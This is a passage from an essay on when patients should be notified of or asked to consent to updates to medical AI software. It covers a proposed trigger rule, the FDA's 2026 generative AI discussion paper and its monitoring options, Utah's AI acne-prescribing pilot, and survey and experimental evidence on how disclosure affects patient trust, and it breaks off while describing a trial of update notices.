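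She would probably not get such a letter every year, because makers had seldom updated the devices that Wu and colleagues counted. If she came to her appointment without replying, the programme should be cautious about treating her attendance as consent, because she may have come for the mammogram without reading the letter. SACHRP accepts that a research participant may sometimes show continuing consent by continuing to attend, but that participant has heard the new information.

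Refusing a new version of the software would do a patient little good if the screening programme used software because it was short of radiologists. She might then have to choose between the new version and no screening at all. In that case the programme should notify her of the change rather than ask for her consent, because asking would suggest a choice she doesn't have.

A third woman has a monitor under her skin that detects dangerous heart rhythms and alerts her clinic. She depends on it constantly, and an update would change a device already inside her body. Her position is much like that of a trial participant still receiving treatment. HHS recognises in a footnote to its table that treatment with an implant may never count as complete, and it leaves the study team and the IRB to decide whether participants should sign again.

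She can also refuse by keeping the old version, which the other two women may not be able to do. It is already in her monitor and will stay there unless someone replaces it, just as the old software stayed in the pacemakers of patients who declined the 2017 update. Refusing may still be risky if the old version has a security gap or the maker stops supporting it. Like a participant leaving a trial, she would need to know what could go wrong and what the clinic would do about it.

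If the monitor learned continuously from her own heartbeat, there might be no old version to keep, and nobody could ask her about every adjustment. She could only agree to limits in advance, and the clinic would ask her again before anyone widened them. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) describes an intermediate approach, in which a model learns in distinct stages and each stage produces a new version. She could then accept or refuse each version.

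### A simple trigger rule

Clinics could not ask patients about every update without wearing them out, so they would need a rule for deciding which updates to mention. One possible rule compares the current version with the one the patient was last told about:

- **Neither notice nor consent** if missed cases per 100 people with the disease and false alarms per 100 people without it have both moved by less than five, and the software has the same role.
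- **Notice** if either figure has moved by five or more in either direction, or the software has taken over a task from a clinician.
- **Consent** if the change calls for notice, leaves some patients worse off or takes a clinician out of the decision, and the patient can refuse it without losing the care itself.

Five is an arbitrary figure, and a clinic might choose a lower one for a disease that kills quickly. The woman scanned once was never told about any version, so for her the rule has nothing to compare. It gives these answers for the other two patients, if the monitor's error rates changed in the same way as the scan software's:

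| Change | Woman screened every year | Woman with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases fall from 10 to 5 per 100, false alarms rise from 10 to 18 | Notice, or consent if she can have a reading without the software | Consent, if she can safely keep the old version |
| Missed cases fall from 59.0 to 55.4 per 100, false alarms from 13.4 to 12.0 (Fibresolve's second version) | Neither | Neither |
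| The software gains a task that does not concern her | Neither | Neither |
| The software starts clearing normal results without a clinician | Notice, or consent if a clinician's reading is available | Consent, if a clinician can go on checking her results |

The rule would spare patients notice of most of the updates that Wu and colleagues counted, which largely added functions or marketing claims. It would also sometimes require notice of a change that the regulator had allowed. Fibresolve's change control plan required the maker to rule out a loss of ten percentage points. With enough test patients, a version that was six points worse could pass, and the rule would still require the change to be disclosed to returning patients.

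But the rule fails for the 2017 pacemaker update. It would not require consent, because the update was not meant to change how well the pacemaker worked, yet installing the update could occasionally disable the device. The FDA was right to advise patients and doctors to discuss it. For implanted devices, the rule should therefore also require consent when installing an update poses a physical risk.

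The rule also does not account for how common the disease is. In the first row of the table, the error rates change by the same amount at a hospital that scans sick patients and at one that screens healthy people. But at the screening hospital, the update finds fewer extra cases while adding about as many false alarms. Both hospitals would send a notice, but each notice would need its own figures.

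Averages can also hide harm to a particular group. Hatherley and Sparrow cite a model that classed people with asthma as low-risk when they came to an emergency department with pneumonia, because of a misleading pattern in its training data. If an update introduced a mistake like that, the overall figures might hardly move, since most patients do not have asthma. The clinic would have to apply the rule to each group separately, but figures for small groups are unreliable. Among 20 people with a disease, one extra missed case would reach the five-point threshold. Pooling results from many hospitals would help, but it could hide a problem at one of them.

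Hospitals could also avoid asking for consent by never offering an alternative, as they could under the framework Mello and colleagues proposed. A regulator might require implant makers to support the old version for a fixed period unless it was unsafe. A similar duty for scans would mean paying for spare software or extra radiologists, perhaps for very few patients.

The rule depends on someone measuring the device's performance in each hospital, even when the maker has released no update. If a new scanner made the software miss more cancers, the rule would require notifying returning patients. A hospital that noticed the problem could help those patients more by correcting it or switching the software off.

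## The view that regulators and hospitals should carry the burden instead

A patient who learns that her hospital's software has become less accurate cannot repair it, but the maker, the hospital or a regulator can act. On this view, they therefore have the main duty to patients. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) make this case in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, an editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics. They object to treating a patient's consent as a substitute for proof that the software works, though they do not argue that hospitals should keep quiet about AI.

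### What consent cannot excuse

Consent can make an otherwise wrong or even illegal act acceptable, as when a patient lets a surgeon operate. Spector-Bagdady and London argue that it cannot do this for software that is unsafe, ineffective or unfair, because patients can neither assess nor fix such faults. A health system must have enough evidence about a tool before it makes sense to ask whether using it is a choice for the individual patient.

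Sometimes it is, and their example is a chatbot that screens people for depression before a therapy appointment, which some patients might welcome and others avoid. They contrast it with an alert in a hospital's records system that warns staff when a patient is at high risk of sepsis. Usually neither the patient nor the clinician can opt out of the alert. They group the alert with a hospital's standards for buying equipment or keeping an operating theatre sterile, which no hospital could set by asking patients one at a time.

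The software that marked the woman's chest scan is much more like the sepsis alert than the chatbot. On this view, her hospital owed her good evidence that the software worked but did not need her permission to run it. Spector-Bagdady and London do not discuss updates, but their reasoning implies that the hospital needed evidence about last month's version too, since results for the old one might no longer apply.

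Spector-Bagdady and London are also sceptical of the forms that patients sign on arrival, which already cover billing, security and whatever the state requires. Patients rarely read or understand these forms, and anyone who objects must go without care at that clinic. They call this "front-door consent" and consider it both coerced and often unwitting. Adding a paragraph about AI to the forms would be no better. The Texas law that lets a provider disclose its use of AI through a web link requires no signature, but it leaves the patient in much the same position.

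Cohen thought a doctor's legal duty to tell patients about the use of AI was probably strongest where the doctor lacked good grounds for trusting it. Spector-Bagdady and London accept that a reasonable patient would want to know this, but they argue that asking the patient's permission does not make it right to use a tool the doctor has credible reason to think is faulty.

This is convincing for faulty tools, but many updates are not faulty. People could have excellent evidence for the update that found five more cases of disease per 1,000 patients and raised 72 more false alarms, and still disagree about whether it was an improvement. Somebody has to choose for everyone the hospital scans. Spector-Bagdady and London say that such decisions should not be "blind to patient preferences", although preferences alone cannot determine them. A hospital could ask a panel of patients how many false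 alarms they would accept for each extra cancer found. The woman would still have no veto, but people like her would have had some influence on the threshold.

Regulators have a similar timing problem, since they usually examine a device before it has been used on most of its patients. Boris Babic and three colleagues, including Cohen and Gerke, argued in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019) that regulators should concentrate less on planning for future changes to an algorithm and more on continuously monitoring its risks. Dataset shift is the best argument for their proposal, because no list of permitted changes covers it and only someone monitoring the results will notice it.

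### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA has moved some way towards this position. According to Medical Device Network, the agency noted in 2025 that stored data and fixed benchmarks give a baseline for a device but are not designed to predict how it will behave in a changing clinic. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper issued in August 2026, asks the public how the agency should test and monitor devices that generate text, images or other content. The paper is not guidance, proposes no change of policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

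Very few such devices exist. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found that the agency did not appear to have authorised any. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, counts one, cleared in December 2025, which converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol. The FDA's discussion paper probably would not cover software that only marks spots on a scan, but it might cover software that drafts the radiologist's report. However, Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) suggests that if the FDA relies more on monitoring for generative devices, it may do the same for other types.

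The agency would rank a device's functions on two scales. One is how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke
- directing someone to act, such as strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care
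- taking action under a clinician's supervision
- taking action with no supervision

The other scale is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software is equally independent in both cases. Software that only gives information can also rank high, because a patient wrongly told that their chest pain doesn't need a trip to hospital may die.

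Two details of this scheme fit Spector-Bagdady and London's argument, because in both the patient's inability to check the software is a reason to ask more of the maker. The FDA is considering whether functions that patients use directly carry more risk, since patients are less able to tell when an output is wrong. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice any less directive.

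Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say what evidence or monitoring each part of the grid would require. Formal policy may be years away, since the FDA's main guidance on AI devices that change came years after the 2019 paper that led to it.

### Testing a device like a doctor

If a device accepts any question, nobody can test it on all of them. Medical schools have the same problem with doctors, so the FDA uses their approach of testing a range of skills and then observing performance in practice.

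The examination would consist of benchmarks run on the finished product, not just the language model inside it. Innolitics lists ten elements from which the FDA and the maker would choose according to the device's use and risk. They include recognising an emergency, staying within the device's permitted tasks, flagging uncertainty, and performing equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy. For the second stage, clinical confirmation, the maker could use anything from stored patient data to a randomised trial. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a working clinic but nobody treating the patients sees its output.

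After the device goes on sale, the maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for gradual decline, using the results from before sale as a baseline. After changing the model, its instructions or its sources, the maker could rerun the tests and compare the scores. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising, though someone would have to evaluate those too.

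Changes that a supplier makes to an underlying model are the hardest to control. The FDA asks how device makers should detect them, and whether suppliers might voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including a commitment to give notice of updates. It concedes that suppliers have little incentive to file. In 2024 Innolitics proposed rerunning a performance test every night, so that an unannounced change would show up by the next morning.

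A nightly test on a fixed set of cases would be a good way to detect a supplier's change, but it would miss dataset shift because the test cases stay the same while the hospital's patients change. The score could hold steady for years as the readings got worse. Someone has to look at recent patients to detect this, which is slower and costs more. Innolitics would generate artificial test cases to suit each site, but these would help only if they were updated as the real patients changed.

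The FDA has not decided how much control it wants over changes to generative AI devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA permission before each change. Predetermined change control plans fall between the two, although Hall Render doubts that makers can specify a generative device's changes far enough ahead.

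The FDA lists the topics of its paper as risk, evaluation before sale, monitoring afterwards and "other topics", and does not mention telling patients. The summaries by Arnold & Porter, Hall Render, Crowell & Moring and Covington describe no proposal to tell patients that a device has changed. The nearest thing is public reporting, which Lenz lists among the features of the oversight of doctors that the agency took as its model. If the FDA required makers to publish the results of each retest, a patient or her doctor could at least look them up.

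At a meeting of the FDA's digital health advisory committee in November 2024, Cordovano, who spoke for patients, asked the agency to recognise patients as end users of generative AI devices and to give them a structured way to report back. "We have no idea where [AI is] being applied in our care," she said, according to MedTech Dive. The committee agreed that it may be important for patients to know when they are using such a device.

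### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most important question for consent is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker promises closer monitoring later.

Innolitics had lobbied for this trade and calls it better for both companies and the agency. It argues that a study done months before launch tests only one version of the software on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company that has nothing to sell yet. Monitoring covers the versions that hospitals use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The point about versions is a good one, because a large trial of the first version gives less and less information about the current one when a device changes often. But Innolitics is a consultancy paid by companies that would save money under the trade, and it says little about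 the patients who use the device while the monitoring evidence is being gathered.

If a maker tests a device on 100 people with a disease and it detects the disease in 90 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 94 per cent, allowing for chance. With 400 people and the same result, the range would be about 87 to 93 per cent. An agency that accepts the smaller study exposes the first patients to a device that could miss 17 cases in every 100. Monitoring will eventually narrow the range, but it relies on data from patients who have already been exposed to that risk.

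Lenz doubts that the FDA can easily accept less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The agency has told manufacturers, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, that data collected after sale can sometimes make up for open questions about effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for the monitoring, whereas its ideas about testing before sale seem to fit the existing process. The risk is that the FDA could start accepting weaker evidence under its current powers, then find that it cannot require the monitoring meant to compensate.

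### Who would do the monitoring

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the makers held responsible, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

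Business groups accept risk-based rules but want them narrow. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two scales to decide how much evidence to ask for, but opposes using them to create new legal classes of device. It objects to the word "competency", which might imply that software has general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. It also urges the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it. A tool that gathers information for a later appointment is less risky than one that tells a patient to change her dose tonight, but the FDA's second scale can already distinguish the two, and the patient is equally unable to check either.

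*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients and their representatives also commented. An earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices in use drew more than 100 responses. MedTech Dive reported that patients called for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups thought that reporting was the manufacturers' job, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. The positions had been similar in January 2025, when *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) described the device lobby AdvaMed defending the agency's existing powers and the American College of Radiology asking for updated ones.

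Everyone in these exchanges has a reason to assign the work to somebody else, but the medical groups are right that a single hospital would struggle to do it alone. A hospital might scan 1,000 patients a year, 100 of whom have the disease, with software that misses an average of 10 of those cases. If an update or a new scanner raised the average to 15, the hospital would still see fewer than 15 missed cases in nearly half of years. If nothing had changed, it would see 15 or more in about 7 per cent of years by chance. Ten such hospitals pooling their results would expect 100 missed cases in a normal year and 150 after the decline, a difference far too large to attribute to chance.

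These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the hospital learns about every case its software missed. A missed cancer may be found a year later, at a different hospital, or never.

So the maker or the regulator has to collect the results, but neither can do so without the hospitals. Only the hospital knows that it has bought a new scanner or that its radiologists have stopped looking at areas the tool leaves unmarked. Hall Render advises hospitals to test tools on their own patients, review outputs, train staff, report incidents and coordinate with the maker. Before radiologists rely on a new version, a hospital could also run the old and new versions on a few hundred past scans with known answers. This comparison would be much more sensitive than a yearly count because it shows every scan on which the two versions disagree. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association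 has told the FDA that gaps remain in monitoring after deployment.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah offers a small example of supervision that loosens as evidence accumulates. Doctronic's pilot there covers only prescription renewals, but in October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a state-approved pilot in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

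This is sensible for acne creams, where a mistake rarely does lasting harm, but the number of patients would be far too small for anything dangerous. If the system makes no serious error with its first 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 100. After 500 patients without a serious error, the rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000. A reviewer who checks only a sample after that may wait a long time to see a rare mistake.

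The stages are also based on the number of patients, which makes sense only while the system stays the same. If the company replaced its model after the 500th patient, the next patient would get an unfamiliar system under the lightest supervision. A regulator could solve this by moving the pilot back a stage after any substantial change and requiring it to qualify again before it advances. This would tie supervision to the version of the system, which a single authorisation fails to do.

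Acne patients can see a doctor instead, a choice the woman with the chest scan did not have. By Spector-Bagdady and London's own distinction, that makes the service a proper subject for consent. The most important thing to tell a patient is whether a doctor will check her prescription before she uses it. A doctor will do so for patient 90 but not for patient 110, so a consent form written for the first group would mislead the second. Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* quotes John Whyte of the American Medical Association making a related point about Utah's earlier pilot, that patients must be able to trust that these technologies are "subject to meaningful oversight".

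### Whether the first patients should be asked

Critics can reply that this view requires patients to trust work they cannot see. Monitoring may be limited, given how few healthcare organisations felt very confident of spotting new AI risks, and patients have no way to find out. The maker, who has most of the data, also profits from favourable results. The FDA wants assessors who are independent of both the maker and the model's supplier, which would help, but so far this idea appears only in a discussion paper.

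The proposed trade strengthens the complaint. If the FDA accepts more uncertainty at the start, the first patients bear a risk that benefits later patients, and the research rules require consent in that situation. The agency has combined general sale with research consent before, in the follow-up study it required for Motiva's breast implants.

Spector-Bagdady and London could answer that consent does not improve weak evidence, so a device that is too uncertain to use on patients without asking them is just as uncertain after they agree. This answer doesn't distinguish faulty devices from unproven ones. A hospital should not use a tool it knows to be faulty, even with consent, but an unproven tool may be worth trying. Medicine has long allowed people to accept that kind of uncertainty for themselves, provided that they understand it and an independent committee has judged the risk reasonable.

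A better answer is to reduce the uncertainty before any patient depends on the software. In shadow deployment, the device reads scans from the hospital's own patients while radiologists work as they did before. After some months the hospital knows roughly what the software misses, without having put any patient at risk. It could do the same with each major update, though this would delay any benefit. Some uncertainty would remain for the first patients after the software goes into use, because shadow deployment cannot show how radiologists will behave once they see its marks.

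Asking those patients for consent to scan-reading software would do little good unless the hospital could offer a reading without the software. The objection succeeds for a device that a patient can decline in favour of a doctor, such as an automatic eye test or the acne service. If a regulator lets such a device on to the market early in return for a promise of later monitoring, the clinic should tell patients that evidence is still being collected and ask whether they want to use the device.

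## Whether the information matters to patients and what telling them does

A clinic that asks patients whether they want to use an unproven device assumes that some will refuse. Other claims about disclosure also depend on how patients would react. Hatherley saw no evidence that people who distrust algorithms distrust doctors who use them, while Mello and colleagues think many patients would see their care differently if they knew AI had guided it. There is now evidence on both points, mostly from people asked to imagine being patients.

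### What the surveys asked

Mello and colleagues cite findings that 60 per cent of American adults would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, and that 63 per cent say it is "very true" that they would want to be notified of its use.

The 60 per cent figure comes from *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023), which reports a survey of 11,004 adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, in December 2022. When asked how they would feel if their provider "relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments", 23 per cent said they would be very uncomfortable and 37 per cent somewhat uncomfortable.

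"Relied on" could suggest that the AI makes the decision. In the same survey, half the sample read about AI that learns from images to detect skin cancer, and 65 per cent of them would want it in their own screening. That tool is much more like the software that marked the woman's chest scan, so the 60 per cent figure is a poor guide to how patients like her would react. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* also found a warmer response to AI that *assists* diagnosis, with 62 per cent of 12,652 hospital patients positive about hospitals that use it.

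The 63 per cent figure comes from Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. In June and July 2023 they showed 2,021 adults a video about medical AI, then asked how true it was that notice of its use in their own care was important to them. Only 4.8 per cent chose "not at all" true. The other three answers, "somewhat", "fairly" and "very" true, all expressed some agreement, which may have inflated the result. But an earlier study used the same scale to ask about notice when researchers use people's health records or tissue samples. The average was 3.39 out of 4 for AI, against 3.15 for records and 3.13 for samples.

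*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports similar results from a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Seventy-two per cent thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. Half the sample also answered questions about particular tasks, and 81 per cent of that half wanted to know if AI analysed their scans. The 72 per cent does not establish a rise from the earlier notification figure of 63 per cent, because the questions and answer scales were different. Comfort cannot be compared over time either, because Pew's published results for June 2026 do not repeat the 2022 question about it.

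Fifty-six per cent wanted to know even if AI scheduled their appointments, so for many people the wish to know does not depend on medical risk. It also varies between groups. In the Pew Research Center's breakdown by race, 85 per cent of White adults but 65 per cent of Black adults wanted to know about AI that analyses scans. This gap is a reason not to leave patients to raise the subject. If a maker trained its software on too few Black people, Black patients may have more reason to ask about it.

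Most respondents had never knowingly received care that involved AI. Only 16 per cent said a provider had used it, and 46 per cent were unsure. According to Healthcare Dive, 71 per cent of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US reported using predictive AI in 2024.

### Wanting to know and deciding differently

The materiality test in *Canterbury* concerns the patient's decision. A patient can strongly want to know a fact and still make the same decision after learning it, so the surveys on whether patients want to be told about AI do not show that its use is material in the legal sense.

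Several smaller studies suggest that many patients want information more than they want a choice. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* reports the opinions of 21 members of hospital patient and family councils. On average, they agreed that all patients should be informed about how AI is used (4.48 out of 5) but were neutral about a right to opt out (3.33). *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (Phelps, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of patients of a public health system in San Francisco. Ninety-two per cent wanted notice, though about 64 per cent would trust the recommendations that AI gave their doctors. Only 5 per cent of the patients approached replied, so the percentages for all the system's patients may be quite different.

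Patients who had had an AI-assisted colonoscopy disagreed about whether they should be able to refuse the AI, according to *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy*. Some would have liked the invitation to mention the AI, partly so that they could refuse it. Many thought patients should not have that choice, because the AI was part of a standard procedure that they were free to decline altogether. In the focus groups on heart care described in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, people generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI.

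For *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Robertson, Woods and colleagues interviewed 24 patients in Arizona. Nearly all would have relied heavily on their doctor to decide whether to use AI, but most still wanted to know about it. The researchers took this as a sign that AI use is material to informed consent. That inference is too quick, because a patient who wants to know but would leave the decision to her doctor has a good claim to be told, and a weaker claim that the information would have affected her consent.

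In Pew's 2026 survey, 63 per cent of respondents wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and only 21 per cent were comfortable with the say they had. Pew did not ask what they would do with more say. To find out whether information changes decisions, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others, and compare the two groups' choices.

### Experiments that mention AI to some people and not to others

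In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde surveyed 1,276 American adults for *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Each participant saw an advertisement for an invented family doctor. One group's advertisement did not mention AI, while the other three groups read that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment, respectively. Participants then rated the doctor on five-point scales.

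Average willingness to book an appointment was 3.61 when the advertisement did not mention AI and 3.16 when it mentioned diagnostic AI, a standardised effect size of 0.40. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had read about diagnostic AI would be less willing about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the mention made no difference. Trust fell from 3.88 to 3.62. Administrative AI also reduced willingness, to 3.32, although it poses little risk of a wrong diagnosis.

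This is fairly good evidence that mentioning AI can put people off a doctor they have never met, but weaker evidence about hospital patients. Doctors advertise what they are proud of, so readers may have wondered why this one chose to promote software. Readers could also easily reject the doctor, whereas the woman with the chest scan would have had to find another hospital.

In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to hers in two experiments in Germany. Participants imagined four visits to an eye clinic. In some versions the doctor worked without AI, in others the AI only highlighted features in the images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision.

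In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the decision was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when the AI highlighted features and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Only the drop for suggested diagnoses was statistically significant. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed little, at 5.55, 5.62 and 5.42 respectively.

The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. Trust was lowest, at 4.87, when the doctor looked at a suggested diagnosis and the images together. It was 5.35 when the doctor formed an opinion first, slightly above the 5.17 for no AI. People seem to care more about whether the doctor still thinks independently than about whether the doctor uses AI. A notice that says only that a hospital "may use" AI doesn't tell patients whether the doctor will form an independent opinion.

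The participants were mostly women in their twenties, many of them part-time students, and few are likely to have had much experience of eye disease. All four visits also ended with a worrying result that called for treatment, and people may follow such advice to be safe, whatever they think of the method. The researchers suspect that AI would have made more difference if the results had been reassuring. The woman with the chest scan received a clear report, and a patient who doubts one has a reason to ask for another reading.

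In a third setting, disclosure had very little effect. In late 2023, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues sent invented exchanges between patients and doctors to members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system, and 1,455 replied (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025). A language model wrote some of the doctors' answers and physicians wrote others. The researchers labelled each answer as written by AI or by a human, or left it unlabelled, regardless of who had written it, so some labels were false.

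Readers preferred the answers that AI had actually written, by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label, and by 0.13 compared with a human label. Seventy-eight per cent were satisfied with answers labelled as AI, compared with 81 per cent for answers with no label. The seriousness of the topic, which ranged from a repeat prescription to a possible cancer, did not significantly change the label's effect.

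Any loss of trust from telling patients about AI, which some opponents of disclosure fear, was tiny at Duke. But the committee members were volunteers, were mostly well educated, and were not reading about their own health. The researchers later asked which of five disclosures people liked best. The most popular, with 33 per cent of first choices, described a message as "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That wording does not mention AI or indicate how much of the message the tools wrote. A hospital that chose its notices by popularity might choose one that patients liked because it told them little.

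### Accuracy and oversight

An update is more likely to change how well software performs than whether a hospital uses it. Two American experiments varied what people knew about performance.

Robertson and colleagues surveyed 2,675 adults in early 2021. Participants imagined that they might have leukaemia or a sleep disorder and chose between a specialist and a clinic where AI did all the analysis. After weighting to match the population, 52.9 per cent chose the specialist. Reading that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by a factor of 1.48. If half of patients would have chosen the AI clinic anyway, that would raise the share to about 60 per cent. Many people would therefore still choose the specialist after reading that the AI was more accurate. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes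 a similar result from earlier work by Longoni and Bonezzi, in which 26 per cent signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40 per cent for one by a human provider. In both studies the AI replaced the clinician, so the results are more relevant to automatic eye screening than to software used by a radiologist.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to imagine having AI examine a photograph of a rash. Each person compared six pairs of visits that differed at random in six features, and chose one visit from each pair. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the chance that people choose a visit.

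| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
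| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 |
| AI trained mostly on white, male, wealthy patients | No information about the data | No significant change |

Performance affected people's choices more than anything else, which suggests that a large change in accuracy would be material to many of them, though smaller changes may not be. By these estimates, an update that took software from a specialist's level to a general practitioner's would make people about six points less likely to choose it, half the effect of losing FDA approval. Fibresolve's second version, which improved sensitivity by less than four percentage points, would probably have stayed in the same performance category. People chose between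 verbal descriptions, and they might react differently if told how many cancers the software missed.

The result for biased training data is harder to interpret. Perhaps people did not see why such data might make the software worse for them, or perhaps those who read nothing about the data already assumed they were biased. Either way, a warning that only describes the training data may do little for the patients it is meant to protect. They would probably need to know how often the software is wrong for people like them.

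None of these experiments tested whether people react to an update. The rash experiment did not test the effect of disclosing AI either, because every visit in it involved AI. Robertson and colleagues came closest to addressing change, because all their participants read that the AI system "gets more accurate in its diagnoses" with every case. But no participants read about a system that stayed the same or might get worse.

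### What patients take in

A notice can only affect a decision if the patient understands it. In Pew's 2026 survey, 607 people said a provider had used AI in their care. Only 22 per cent of them said they understood very or extremely well how it was used, and 32 per cent said they understood this not too well or not at all. People rated their own understanding, so some who felt well informed may have been wrong.

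The German experiments included a more direct test, although the researchers meant it as a check on their method. After reading four accounts of a visit, participants had to say whether the doctor had used AI and, if so, whether it had only highlighted features or had also suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, 95 of 625 people got this wrong and the researchers excluded them. The accounts deliberately used no headings or bold type to draw attention to the AI. A line about software in a hospital's arrival forms is hardly more prominent, and patients filling in those forms have more to worry about than these participants did.

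Other ways of giving information can help patients understand it. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial by Aydin and colleagues among patients due to have a coronary angiogram, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Patients who could ask a language model questions understood the risks significantly better than those who had only the usual conversation with a doctor, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. This is a reason for caution about the Duke study and others like it, because patients' satisfaction may not show whether they have learned anything.

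The case for shorter or staged information is less certain. The colonoscopy patients wanted any information about AI to be brief, to avoid needless worry, but their preference does not show that brief information is easier to understand. Breast implant checklists are far shorter than the brochures but harder to read. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare*, a review of videos, apps and chatbots, concludes that digital tools can improve understanding, and that patients found it particularly helpful to control the speed and timing of the information. This gives some support to a short notice with optional further detail, but does not show that patients would open the detail. People in the dynamic consent projects mostly ignored routine messages.

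### How the evidence bears on the five views

Hatherley's claim that evidence is missing no longer holds, because people in both countries thought less of a doctor who used diagnostic AI, at least in some versions of the experiments. But the American results also support his argument that measuring people's reactions cannot settle what doctors must disclose, since people rated doctors lower even for using AI in administration. If that reaction were enough to make a fact material, doctors might have to tell patients about their scheduling software before an operation.

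The evidence gives more support to writers who want disclosure when AI shapes a decision. Large majorities want to know about AI that reads scans, and the German participants distinguished software that highlights from software that proposes a diagnosis, much as Rodriguez's rule would. These findings are a good argument for notifying patients, but a weaker one for the legal claim that doctors who say nothing have failed to obtain informed consent, because willingness to follow advice changed so little.

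The evidence has little bearing on the view that continuous learning is research. Robertson and colleagues told all participants that the AI clinic would add their data to its system, and nearly half still chose it, but without a comparison group there is no way to tell how many people this information deterred. Researchers must normally ask for consent anyway, even if they expect almost everyone to agree.

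The evidence for renewed consent is only indirect. The rash experiment suggests that patients care about accuracy, and so presumably about large changes in it, but it gives no evidence that they would read an update notice or act on it.

In the same experiment, people favoured AI that had FDA approval or a clinician present, which gives some support to those who would rather rely on regulators and hospitals. Spector-Bagdady, who argued against treating disclosure as absolution, co-authored the study. But participants could only take these safeguards into account because the researchers had described them, so oversight that patients never hear about can do little to earn their trust, even though it may protect them.

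### A trial of update notices

The best place to test an update notice would be a breast-screening programme, where women return regularly and the clinic could offer a reading without the software. The programme would wait for a real update that changed the error rates, then randomly assign women to receive one of four invitation letters:

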